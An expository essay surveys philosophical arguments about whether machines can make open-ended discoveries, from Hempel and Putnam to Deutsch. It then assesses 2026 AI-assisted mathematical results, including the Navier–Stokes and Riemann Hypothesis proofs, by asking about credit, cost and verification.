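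Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends largely on the observer. Hughes and colleagues describe a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, an engineering student finds them both new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft design finds nothing new in them. The observer also chooses how to measure error, which determines what counts as interesting, and how long to watch. A game-playing agent called AdA was open-ended over about a month of training, because it kept producing new abilities for that long before the novelty started to level off.

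Taken literally, the conditions classify some systems that discover nothing as open-ended. Suppose a counter goes up or down by 1 at each toss of a coin. At step t, the best prediction of its value at a later step T is its current value, and the expected squared error is T − t, the number of tosses still to come. This error grows as T increases and shrinks as t increases, so the counter meets both conditions for an observer who measures error this way.

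Hughes and colleagues also count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, as open-ended, because it kept finding strategies that experts considered unlikely and people who studied its games played better against it. So by their definition, a machine was already open-ended in one narrow field in 2016. The language models of 2024 didn't meet the definition, because each had learned from a fixed body of text, and an observer who could model that text would eventually stop being surprised. Hughes and colleagues say this may change if developers keep retraining a model on new data, or if something outside the model checks which of its ideas are valid.

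In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden instead distinguished exploring a *conceptual space* from transforming it. A conceptual space is a structured way of thinking, such as Euclidean geometry or tonal music, whose rules determine which ideas are possible in it. Someone who proves a new theorem about triangles explores Euclid's space. Mathematicians transformed it when they dropped the parallel postulate, which had ruled out hyperbolic geometry.

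Whether a discovery counts as exploration or transformation depends on where the observer draws the boundary of the conceptual space. Hyperbolic geometry lies outside Euclid's space but inside the space of all consistent sets of axioms, and someone who searches that larger space is only exploring. In 2006 the computer scientist Graham Wiggins generalised this point by describing transformation as exploration of a space whose points are conceptual spaces. So the claim that "machines can only explore" is hard to test until the speaker says which space they can't leave. Boden herself didn't think transformation was beyond computers.

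Most sceptics have something closer to transformation in mind than to novelty and learnability, since they usually deny that a machine could come up with new concepts.

### The claim that discovery has no logic

In 1934 the philosopher Karl Popper wrote that there is no "logical method of having new ideas". Logic, in his view, is for testing a theory once somebody has thought of it, and how they came to think of it is a matter for psychology. Carl Hempel gave a fuller argument in his *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966). It runs roughly like this:

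1. A mechanical method of discovery would be a general rule that takes observations and produces a theory. (Philosophical)
2. Important theories contain concepts that don't occur in the description of the observations. (Empirical)
3. No general rule can produce concepts that its input doesn't contain. (Philosophical)
4. So there is no mechanical method of discovery.

In Hempel's example, people in Galileo's time knew that a suction pump could raise water by only about ten metres. Evangelista Torricelli explained this by supposing that we live at the bottom of a sea of air, whose weight pushes the water up. The idea of a sea of air does not appear in a table of pumps and heights, and Hempel thought it obvious that no rule could derive the idea from such a table.

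Premise 2 is a fair description of the history of science, but premise 3 is false if "produce" means only "write down". A program that lists all texts in order of length will eventually print Torricelli's theory. The list is useless in practice, so the question is whether a program can reach good theories without going through an astronomical number of bad ones.

In *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* (1973), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, separated finding a pattern in data from proving that the pattern will continue. In the letters ABMCDMEFMGHM, for example, every third letter is M and the others run through the alphabet. You could find this pattern by trying every possible rule, but it is much quicker to look for letters that repeat and letters that follow each other in the alphabet. The search is mechanical even though nobody can prove that the next letters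 will be IJM. For Simon, a logic of discovery is a set of standards for judging which ways of searching are efficient.

Pat Langley, Simon and others later wrote a program called BACON that searches in this way. If two quantities rise together, BACON looks at their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it looks at their product. If the result is always the same, it reports a law. Suppose it receives each planet's distance from the Sun, D, in units of the Earth's distance, and the time the planet takes to go round, P, in years:

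| | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Distance D and period P rise together, so the program computes their ratio, D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. Because D²/P rises as D/P falls, the program multiplies those two terms and gets D³/P², which is constant, as Kepler's third law states.

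A later version also introduced new terms. It used measurements of the current through several wires and batteries to give each wire a number that explained the results but wasn't in the data. Physicists call this number conductance. This is a small counterexample to premise 3.

BACON is only a small counterexample, because people chose what to measure and gave the program clean data, and a number attached to each wire is a much simpler idea than a sea of air. Hempel could accept it, since he allowed that rules might work in simple cases such as fitting a curve to points. But then his argument would no longer show that mechanical discovery is impossible, and would become a guess about how far such methods will go.

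Popper's remark is an even weaker argument against machines. A program can carry out a process that has no logical justification. If scientists get their ideas partly by luck and loose association, a program can use random numbers and loose association too.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Popper and Hempel assumed that science needs hypotheses. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap looked for a formula that would calculate the probability of a prediction directly from observations. In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that no such formula could be adequate, and his argument contains a theorem about every program that learns.

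Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version. A predictor receives the digits of a sequence of 0s and 1s one by one and, before each digit, gives the probability that it will be 1. Putnam's two conditions on an ideal predictor are that it eventually learns every sequence a program can generate, and that it is itself a program. No predictor p can meet both, because anyone who has p can construct a sequence like this:

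1. Ask p for the probability that the first digit is 1. If the answer is above 0.5, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
2. Show p the digits so far and ask about the next one. Choose the digit by the same rule.
3. Repeat step 2 for ever.

If p is a program, these steps are a program too, so p should learn the sequence. But p never gives the actual next digit a probability above 0.5.

A rule due to Pierre-Simon Laplace, which one of Carnap's formulas yields in this simple case, shows how this works. After n digits, of which s were 1s, the rule gives another 1 the probability (s + 1)/(n + 2). At the start this is 1/2, so the first digit is 1. The probability is then 2/3, so the next digit is 0. It is 1/2 again, so the next is 1, and then 3/5, so the next is 0. The result is the simple alternating sequence 101010…, which Laplace's rule never learns. A program that also looks for alternating digits does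 learn it, but the same method gives a more complicated sequence that this program can't learn.

To get from this theorem to a conclusion about machines and scientists, you need a second premise:

1. Every program that predicts misses some pattern that a program could generate. (Formal)
2. Scientists' methods would eventually detect any such pattern. (Philosophical if it describes an ideal of science, empirical if it describes people)
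3. So no program has the methods that scientists have.

Putnam assumed premise 2 because he thought an adequate reconstruction of scientific method should be able to learn, for example, that the objects at prime-numbered positions in a row are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. Even if physicists did take it seriously, there are infinitely many other patterns, most of them far too complicated to write down. Nobody has given a good reason to think that people would detect them all.

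Putnam offered a method that he thought did better than Carnap's. People propose hypotheses over time, and the method always accepts the earliest one that fits all the observations so far. If anybody proposes the true hypothesis, the method will eventually accept it and keep it. But this works only because the hypotheses come from outside the method. Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that no program can list every computable hypothesis without including others. If a program supplies the hypotheses, the method as a whole misses some pattern, just as Carnap's does. If Putnam's method may use an unlimited outside supply, Carnap's may use one too. The argument was supposed to settle whether human invention is such a supply and whether any program could replace it.

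### Universal prediction and its price

In 1964, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff tried to describe the best possible predictor for a sequence of digits. One of his ideas was to combine all computable predictors. Each gets a starting weight, with the weights adding up to no more than 1, and predictors that do well gain weight as the digits come in. Suppose a predictor loses −log₂ q points when it gave the actual digit a probability q, so that a 50 per cent guess loses one point. A predictor with a starting weight of 1/1,024 can then beat the combination by at most 10 points in total, however long the sequence is.

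The combination learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's theorem it can't be a program. Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin also worked with a wider class of predictors, based on probabilities that a program can approach from below with better and better estimates. This class has a best member, but Sterkenburg shows that its *predictions* can't be approached from below. If they could, somebody could feed it 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 rose above 50 per cent, then give it a 0, and start again with more 1s. A program could produce this sequence, and the predictor would predict wrongly infinitely often.

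The remaining option is a procedure whose estimates eventually settle on the right prediction, with no sign of when they have done so. A user who needs a prediction by tomorrow has to stop the procedure at some point. If a program sets the stopping point, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's theorem applies to it.

### Learning without knowing that you have learned

Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, studied procedures of this kind, and E. Mark Gold published closely related work in the same issue of the journal. A *trial and error* procedure answers "yes" or "no" and may change its answer any finite number of times. Its last answer must be right, but there need not be a way to tell which answer is last. The self-correcting program in the reply to Lucas solves the halting problem by this standard, because it answers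 "no" unless it finds that a program stops, and then changes its answer to "yes".

Putnam proved exactly which questions such procedures can settle. There must be two tests that a program can carry out on any pair of numbers a and b. If the answer is "yes", some a must pass the first test with every b, and if the answer is "no", some a must pass the second test with every b. You can think of each a as a conjecture and each b as an experiment. The procedure gives the answer supported by the smallest conjecture that has passed every experiment so far. Every wrong conjecture eventually fails, and only finitely many come before the first correct one, so the procedure ends up with the right answer. But it can never signal that its answer is final, because a conjecture that has passed a billion experiments may fail the next one.

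No trial and error procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops on every possible input. Gold also showed that no program can find the rule behind every computable sequence, even if it may revise its conjecture before settling on one. The textbook section *Mind Change Complexity* notes that the usual definition of such learning sets no limit on the number of revisions.

These results matter for the debate because scientists seem to be in the same position. Physicists relied on Newton's theory of gravity for more than two centuries before Einstein replaced it, and they can't be certain that Einstein's is final. Requiring a machine to know that a law is true before it counts as having discovered it therefore sets a standard that people don't meet. People keep their best conjecture and drop it when it fails. By that standard, programs can settle many questions that no ordinary decision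 method can.

### Uses that nobody can list

Putnam's sequences consist of 0s and 1s that somebody has already defined. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that living things face a harder problem, because they have to find out what the possibilities are. Their argument is about *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to somebody with a goal. A screwdriver turns screws, but it also opens tins of paint, props up a window and, tied to a stick, spears fish. The steps are roughly these:

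1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. (Philosophical, since it depends on what counts as a use)
2. Nobody can deduce one use from another. That a screwdriver turns screws doesn't imply that it opens tins. (Philosophical)
3. An algorithm can deal only with possibilities from a list fixed in advance. (Roli and colleagues treat this almost as a formal truth, but no theorem establishes it.)
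4. Organisms find and exploit new uses. (Empirical)
5. So organisms do something that no algorithm can do, and algorithms can't achieve general intelligence.

The third premise is the weak one. A program that adds whole numbers can handle sums that nobody has listed, because it has a method instead of a list. A program can also list possible uses mechanically, since any use that somebody can describe in words appears somewhere in the list of all texts. The difficulty is telling which uses would work. A robot can find out by trying, as people do. If it pushes objects under the lid of a tin until one of them lifts the lid, it doesn't need a list that includes "screwdriver as lever".

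Roli and colleagues also have a better argument. What counts as a use depends on a goal, and they hold that organisms have goals of their own because they have to keep themselves alive, whereas a machine's goals come from its makers. This difference may be important, but it concerns where goals come from, and a machine given a goal by its makers could still discover a use that nobody had thought of. To show that no algorithm can discover new uses as organisms do, they also need the premise that an organism's own activity isn't algorithmic. They accept that premise, but their argument about the uses of screwdrivers doesn't prove it.

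### Theories that go against the data

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg make a narrower claim about systems that learn to predict from past data, including language models. Their argument has no formal premise. It combines an empirical claim, that such systems reproduce what was common or likely in their data, with a historical one, that important new theories often contradict most of the evidence and opinion of their time. From these they draw the partly philosophical conclusion that prediction is backward-looking, while people form forward-looking theories that they use to decide which new data to collect.

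Felin and Holweg's main example is the aeroplane. Judging by the record, powered flight looked hopeless in the 1890s, because every machine had failed and the heaviest birds can't fly. The Wright brothers nevertheless believed it was possible. They divided the task into problems of lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to get measurements that nobody had. Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model trained on everything published by 1633, which would presumably have reproduced the view of Galileo's opponents.

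It probably would have, if somebody had asked it for the prevailing view. But a model that gives an idea a low probability can still write it down, and other software can test it. The Wright brothers' success also depended on data from their wind tunnel, where they tested many miniature wings. An agent that can run experiments, or ask somebody to run them, can also get new data. Reinforcement learning weakens the first premise too, since it rewards a model for solutions that succeed, even if they are rare in its training text.

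This leaves a testable claim. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before a certain date, let it propose and analyse experiments, and see whether it arrives at theories that people found later. They would have to keep later knowledge out of both the training text and their own questions, which is difficult. If such models kept failing while models trained on the later texts did well, that would be good evidence for Felin and Holweg's claim.

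Walczak makes a popular version of the argument in *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability*. He argues that AlphaGo could try out an unusual move because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, but nobody can simulate how the world will respond to a new joke or a new line of research. In his view, people sense which new ideas will work by some mechanism that nobody understands, so nobody can build it into a machine. One of his examples is Katalin Karikó, who worked on messenger RNA for decades while most experts dismissed it.

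The experts who dismissed her were also people with the same mechanism, and most of them were wrong. Many other researchers must have spent their careers on unpopular ideas that came to nothing. The example suggests that science works partly because different people pursue different ideas and later find out who was right, which is a kind of search. The fact that nobody understands an ability also doesn't mean a machine can't acquire it, since language models have acquired several such abilities.

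### Deutsch and the missing program

The physicist David Deutsch shares much of this view of knowledge but thinks that machines can create it. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and in a later essay, he argues along these lines:

1. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as you like. (Empirical, because it depends on the laws of physics)
2. The human brain is a finite physical system, and it creates explanations. (Empirical, although some philosophers dispute it)
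3. So some program creates explanations.
4. People don't derive explanations from data. They guess them and then criticise the guesses. (Philosophical, following Popper)
5. Nobody will produce such a program without first understanding how this kind of creativity works. (Philosophical and empirical)
6. Nobody understands it yet. (Empirical)

The first three steps are an argument that machine discovery is possible, and the rest explain why Deutsch didn't expect it to come from better prediction alone. His test is that if you can't program something, you haven't understood it.

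This test is plausible, but premise 5 needs its converse, that if you haven't understood something, you can't produce a program that does it. But evolution produced the human brain without understanding anything, farmers bred better wheat long before anyone knew about genes, and developers of language models often can't explain how a trained model does what it does. Deutsch responds to the example of evolution by doubting that anybody has made artificial evolution create new knowledge. He suspects that the programmers put in the knowledge that seems to come out. That suspicion is reasonable in any particular case, but we have to examine the case to find out whether it is correct.

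Deutsch's ideas have also influenced plans for building such machines. Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite him when they argue that a superhuman system will have to create, refute and refine explanations by testing them against evidence. They didn't think this required a philosophical breakthrough first. They proposed using a language model, which has absorbed much of what people find interesting, to suggest variations, choose tasks of suitable difficulty and pick out promising results, with some outside source of evidence to correct it. In 2024 they thought that only a few steps might remain.

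### Which arguments would also apply to people

If some program could do whatever a human brain does when given the same input, it would make every discovery that people make. A sound argument that no program can make open-ended discoveries would then imply that people can't either. So anyone who uses such an argument to put people ahead of machines must also claim that human thought isn't computable.

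| Argument | Would it also limit people? | Does it need non-computable thought to put people ahead of every program? |
|---|---|---|
| No logic of discovery | Yes, people have no general rule for finding theories either | Yes |
| Putnam's theorem | Yes, if a program could make the same predictions | Yes |
| Uses that nobody can list | Yes, people can't list them either | Yes |
| Theories against the data | No, people do more than predict from data | Yes, but its target is one kind of program |
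| Deutsch's missing program | No | It assumes that thought is computable |

Non-computable thought wouldn't make people universal learners either. For any fixed way of predicting, you can construct a sequence of 0s and 1s that defeats it by always choosing a next digit that it considers no more likely than the other. If the predictor isn't a program, the sequence may not be computable, but the predictor still fails on it. Sterkenburg shows that Putnam's result also holds for predictors that can consult a perfect solver of the halting problem, because each misses some pattern that could be generated with the solver's help.

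*Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019) sorts machines into levels by what they can learn. It finds no working machines at the two highest levels, which include creativity, and suggests that human intelligence is not computable. But that would mean no possible program could reproduce human intelligence, which a survey of machines built by 2019 cannot establish.

*The Limits of Computer Science. Weizsäcker's Argument* (Olszewski, 2024) examines an argument for the opposite conclusion by the German physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. He told sceptics that if they described clearly what a machine can't do, he would use their description as instructions for building a machine that does it. If the description wasn't clear enough for that, he argued, they hadn't told him what the machine can't do.

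This argument overlooks that a description can specify a result without giving a method. For example, "Say of every program whether it stops" is clear, but nobody can build a machine that does it. Olszewski points out that the halting theorem limits people as well if the Church–Turing thesis is true. If the thesis is false, there might be something people can do that no program can. He claims only that this is possible, and he doesn't describe a human method for solving the halting problem.

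Olszewski does suggest one example, the *omega-rule*, which allows you to conclude that every whole number has a property once you have proved it separately for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Together with ordinary axioms of arithmetic, it yields every arithmetical truth. He argues that people have stated this rule, but that no Turing machine can at present simulate it. However, a program can also state the rule, since that only takes printing a sentence. Applying it in full would require going through infinitely many proofs, which no person has ever done.

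## What AI systems have discovered, and how to judge it

None of these arguments shows that a program can't make discoveries, so it makes sense to look at what programs have found so far. Most of the striking cases come from mathematics and from 2026. News reports often say that "AI solved" a problem, which leaves out most of what you need to know to judge the case. Seven questions fill the gap:

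1. Who posed the problem?
2. Who supplied the key idea?
3. How much did people steer the work?
4. Who checked the result?
5. What was already known?
6. What did it cost?
7. Can anyone learn from it?

The answers that matter depend on the claim. To judge whether machine-made proofs are correct, you only need to know who checked them. But a correct proof is not enough to show that machines can have new ideas, because the ideas may have come from a person or the training text.

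### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. Let u be the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f an outside force. For a fluid that can't be compressed, with its density set to 1, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f and ∇·u = 0.

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the effects of pressure, friction and the outside force. The second equation keeps the fluid's volume constant. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the equations would stop describing the fluid at that point.

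The Clay Institute's official version of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. Statements A and B assert that a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth. C and D assert that some smooth flow breaks down under some smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D on 8 September. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest and blows up under a smooth force, although its energy stays finite. This meets the official wording but leaves open whether A and B are true, because they concern fluids with no outside force.

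The problem is hard even with a force, because the rules require the force to be smooth. You can choose any incompressible flow that blows up and use the first equation to calculate the force it needs, but that force usually becomes infinite too. The simpler equation dv/dt = v² + f, for a single speed v and a force f, shows how this can happen and how it can be avoided. The speed v = 2/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1, but it needs the force f = −2/(1 − t)², which also grows without limit. For v = 1/(1 − t), dv/dt and v² are both 1/(1 − t)², so they cancel and f is 0. OpenAI describes a similar cancellation in its proof, where the fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti, and the huge terms in the equation cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

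People at OpenAI chose the problem and managed the work, but according to the company, the mathematics came from the agents. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They then set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, using a new model they had been training since 28 August. For Navier–Stokes, they suggested statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others.

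They also gave the agents some easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents showed that the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction, can blow up with no outside force. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof and later switched them to a newer version of the model. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

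Deciding at the right moment to put everything into one problem is roughly what the head of a large laboratory does, and whoever makes that decision contributes to the result even without doing any mathematics. So the case doesn't show that the agents would have reached the result without human intervention.

The rumour turned out to concern Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had shown that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force, but this did not solve a Millennium problem. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes the Euler equations as a stepping stone to Navier–Stokes. Tao (2026) explains the pair's strategy, which Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed for rougher forces. It repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying ripples to an existing flow. The flow's slower motion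 amplifies each round of ripples exponentially, so that they dominate by the time the next, finer round is added. Tao also says that the pair's arguments contain significant AI input.

Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged that rumours of their method had reached OpenAI, whose researchers then completed the work with a single prompt. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that the proofs differ significantly. It accepts that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first. It also says that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products may have helped to improve its models, which it thinks is unlikely but cannot rule out.

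If that happened, some of the ideas behind the proof may have come from people, even though nobody at OpenAI typed them in. Outsiders can't check this without access to the training data. The dispute doesn't affect the claim that a system of agents can produce a proof this difficult, only the stronger claim that the agents needed no human ideas beyond the published literature, which they could read in a stored copy of the internet. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

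OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, so the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. That share would pay a mathematician $100,000 a year for 65 years. OpenAI may pay much less than its customers do, but the figure also leaves out the cost of training the model.

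OpenAI released a paper along with the Lean proof, so mathematicians can study the argument in ordinary language. The paper is 166 pages long, according to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #210* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said the result, if it held up, was by far the most important proof an AI model had found.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can blow up without any outside force, which OpenAI's proof left open. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reported that the pair had yet to release a numerical certificate on which their proof depends.

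### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number, a + bi, and returns another. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann Hypothesis states that at every other zero, a is exactly 1/2. The positions of these other zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. If a is 1/2 at all of them, the primes occur as regularly as they could.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge adapted the method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an easier counterpart of the hypothesis. To limit how many solutions an equation can have, Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution, as (x − 3)² has at x = 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions, so if it has degree 100 and is zero five times over at each solution, there are at most 20 solutions.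 You can confirm that a zero is repeated by differentiating the polynomial, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

The new proof therefore needed a substitute for repeated zeros. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one of its central ideas is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. With ordinary numbers, for example, if 2⁵, 3⁵ and 5⁵ all divide a whole number, that number is either 0 or at least 24,300,000 in size.

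Alpöge singles out one line of Claude's, expecting it alone to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". To deal with the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift in the chain imitates the effect of a repeated zero. For the primes up to a million, the chain would have about a thousand lifts.

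The later steps use better-known methods. The online guide *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes one hard estimate, an upper limit on certain sums over primes, and how analysis turns this limit into a proof that no zero has *a* > 1/2. The zeros mirror each other across the line *a* = 1/2, so no zero (apart from −2, −4 and so on) has *a* < 1/2 either.

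Alpöge's plan combined two ideas from a simplified version of the problem. He writes that once he had found a similar situation in the full problem, Claude "began to leave me in awe". He admits he has little mastery of one of the fields the proof relies on, so he probably didn't supply the parts that use it himself. Claude apparently contributed at least one decisive idea as well as technical work.

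The evidence for this division of labour is Alpöge's word and a timeline that Claude compiled for him. The Lean code doesn't record who thought of what. Alpöge also works for the company that sells Claude, which had gone public the day before his announcement, though he says a cynical reading of the timing is false. But he has revered this problem since childhood, and few people in that position would give away more credit than they had to.

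Some of the inspiration may have come from another machine-made proof. Alpöge writes that he recognised an argument among OpenAI's results as "Stepanov without multiplicity", meaning without repeated zeros. His timeline begins with a Stepanov-type argument on 6 October, the day OpenAI released several hundred mathematical papers. If he found the argument there, he learned something useful from an AI-generated paper almost as soon as it was released.

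CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that the work with Claude lasted from 6 October to 16 November. No figure for the computing seems to be public, so nobody can compare it with the computing used for the Navier–Stokes proof. There may also be a second proof. Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft, written without AI, with other mathematicians months earlier. They are still working through it. If it is correct, people could prove the hypothesis without AI, but that wouldn't make Claude's contribution any smaller.

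The checking has been unusually thorough. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified the proof on 21 November using several independent checkers. Mint reports that two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Before running the checkers, the organisations converted the proof's code into inert data so that no malicious program hidden in it could interfere.

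*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes separate checks at the University of Waterloo. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files, and nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter version of the proof on 25 November, and six kernels accepted that too. Rubinstein had to run the six-kernel test without the software that isolates a submitted proof, but Andrew Sutherland at MIT used that software and got the same result.

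Jenny Nielsen, a physics graduate student, claimed on the day of the announcement that the proof had a potentially fatal flaw, and many people repeated her claim. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) reports that, according to experts, everything has held up. To cast serious doubt on the proof now, a critic would have to show either that the statement in Mathlib isn't the Riemann Hypothesis or that all the checkers failed.

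Understanding the proof is taking longer. Alpöge's note mentioned a written draft of more than 250,000 pages, and several newspapers repeated the claim, but he later said it was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from the main estimate and reduces that estimate to thirteen further assumptions. The guide doesn't fully prove any of these assumptions, although the Lean code does. Root.cz describes two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI did much of the writing, and nobody independent has reviewed either in full.

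### The unit distance problem

If you place n points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? With four points, the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but two equilateral triangles that share a side and have sides one unit long give five. The mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that for large n, the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than n^(1 + δ) for every δ greater than 0. To disprove this, you need to show that for some fixed δ greater than 0, there are arrangements of more and more points with over n^(1 + δ) such pairs.

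An unreleased OpenAI model produced a disproof in May 2026, while the company was evaluating the model. A person had posed the problem, as with Navier–Stokes and the Riemann Hypothesis, but other people seem to have learned from this answer quickly. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the work has already inspired further developments in both fields. That is the company's own assessment, but others can check it by seeing which later papers use the construction.

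### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them for errors within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports, which leaves 719. Both figures are therefore correct, but neither is a count of discoveries. The manuscripts form 372 families, and a family may include consequences of its main result or other proofs of the same result. (Understanding AI gives a figure of 706 "significant results" without explaining it.)

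The number of attempts matters as well. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each of the 372 families corresponds to about one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about one problem in eleven. That rate is impressive for open questions, but someone who sees only the published results might think the model nearly always succeeds.

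People seem to have steered this work much less than the Navier–Stokes effort. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure and used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Two of the best-known results were exceptions. One of them was about the zeros of the zeta function, and a person also edited its write-up.

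Outsiders can't easily confirm how little help the model had. An independent panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing but didn't disclose the model's name or the prompts, and it published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families. The panel advised on the release but hasn't endorsed the findings.

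The three withdrawals came from one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related papers. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI acknowledges that the rest may contain mistakes. CzechCrunch reports that people have recently found shortcomings in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs too, so it is still worth reading the formal statement and the list of axioms.

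One of the October papers claims that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. This follows from the Riemann Hypothesis, a stronger result that was proved six weeks later. The claim is therefore true, but the paper's argument for it could still be wrong.

### Whether solving problems is the aim of mathematics

People posed the problems in all these cases, and many mathematicians care less about the answers than about what they learn on the way. Work on a hard problem can produce new techniques, reveal connections between fields and raise further questions, as Mint notes. Tao, who won the Fields Medal (one of the highest honours in mathematics), similarly said he valued the Riemann Hypothesis because he expected its proof to need new mathematics or a new connection. If a machine produces a proof that nobody understands, mathematicians get the answer without the insight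 they wanted.

This is a good objection to counting solved problems as a measure of mathematical progress, but a weaker one to the proofs themselves, because a proof can contain a new connection before anybody understands it. According to Root.cz, Rubinstein's analysis of the Riemann proof shows a surprising link between prime numbers, elliptic curves and theta functions. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, expects a correct and understood proof to complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone".

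Whether readers can extract the insight is a separate question. Alpöge suspects that others will simplify the argument massively, probably soon. The code shrank from 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days, but a short proof isn't necessarily clear. Sernau's team also published an edition for readers, which is about four times as long as the compact one. The four-colour theorem is a discouraging precedent. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer in 1976 to prove that four colours are enough for any map, and fifty years later every known proof still relies on a computer to check many cases.

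Being able to use an argument for something new is a better sign that people understand it. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions. An independent check confirmed that the new Lean code compiles. But the code assumes three results from the literature as axioms, and Root.cz reports that these still need to be checked against the published theorems. Even if the extension is right, a mathematician explaining the argument at a blackboard without the code would be stronger evidence of understanding.

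Tao has predicted an era of "big mathematics", in which people and machines collaborate on a large scale, with people doing the creative parts and AI most of the technical work (Willison, 2026). The Riemann proof only partly fits this prediction, because although Alpöge chose the direction, Claude made the proposal that amazed him most. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see the case as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines discover what neither could alone. That describes this case reasonably well, but the October release suggests that AI can also solve many lesser problems with little human help.

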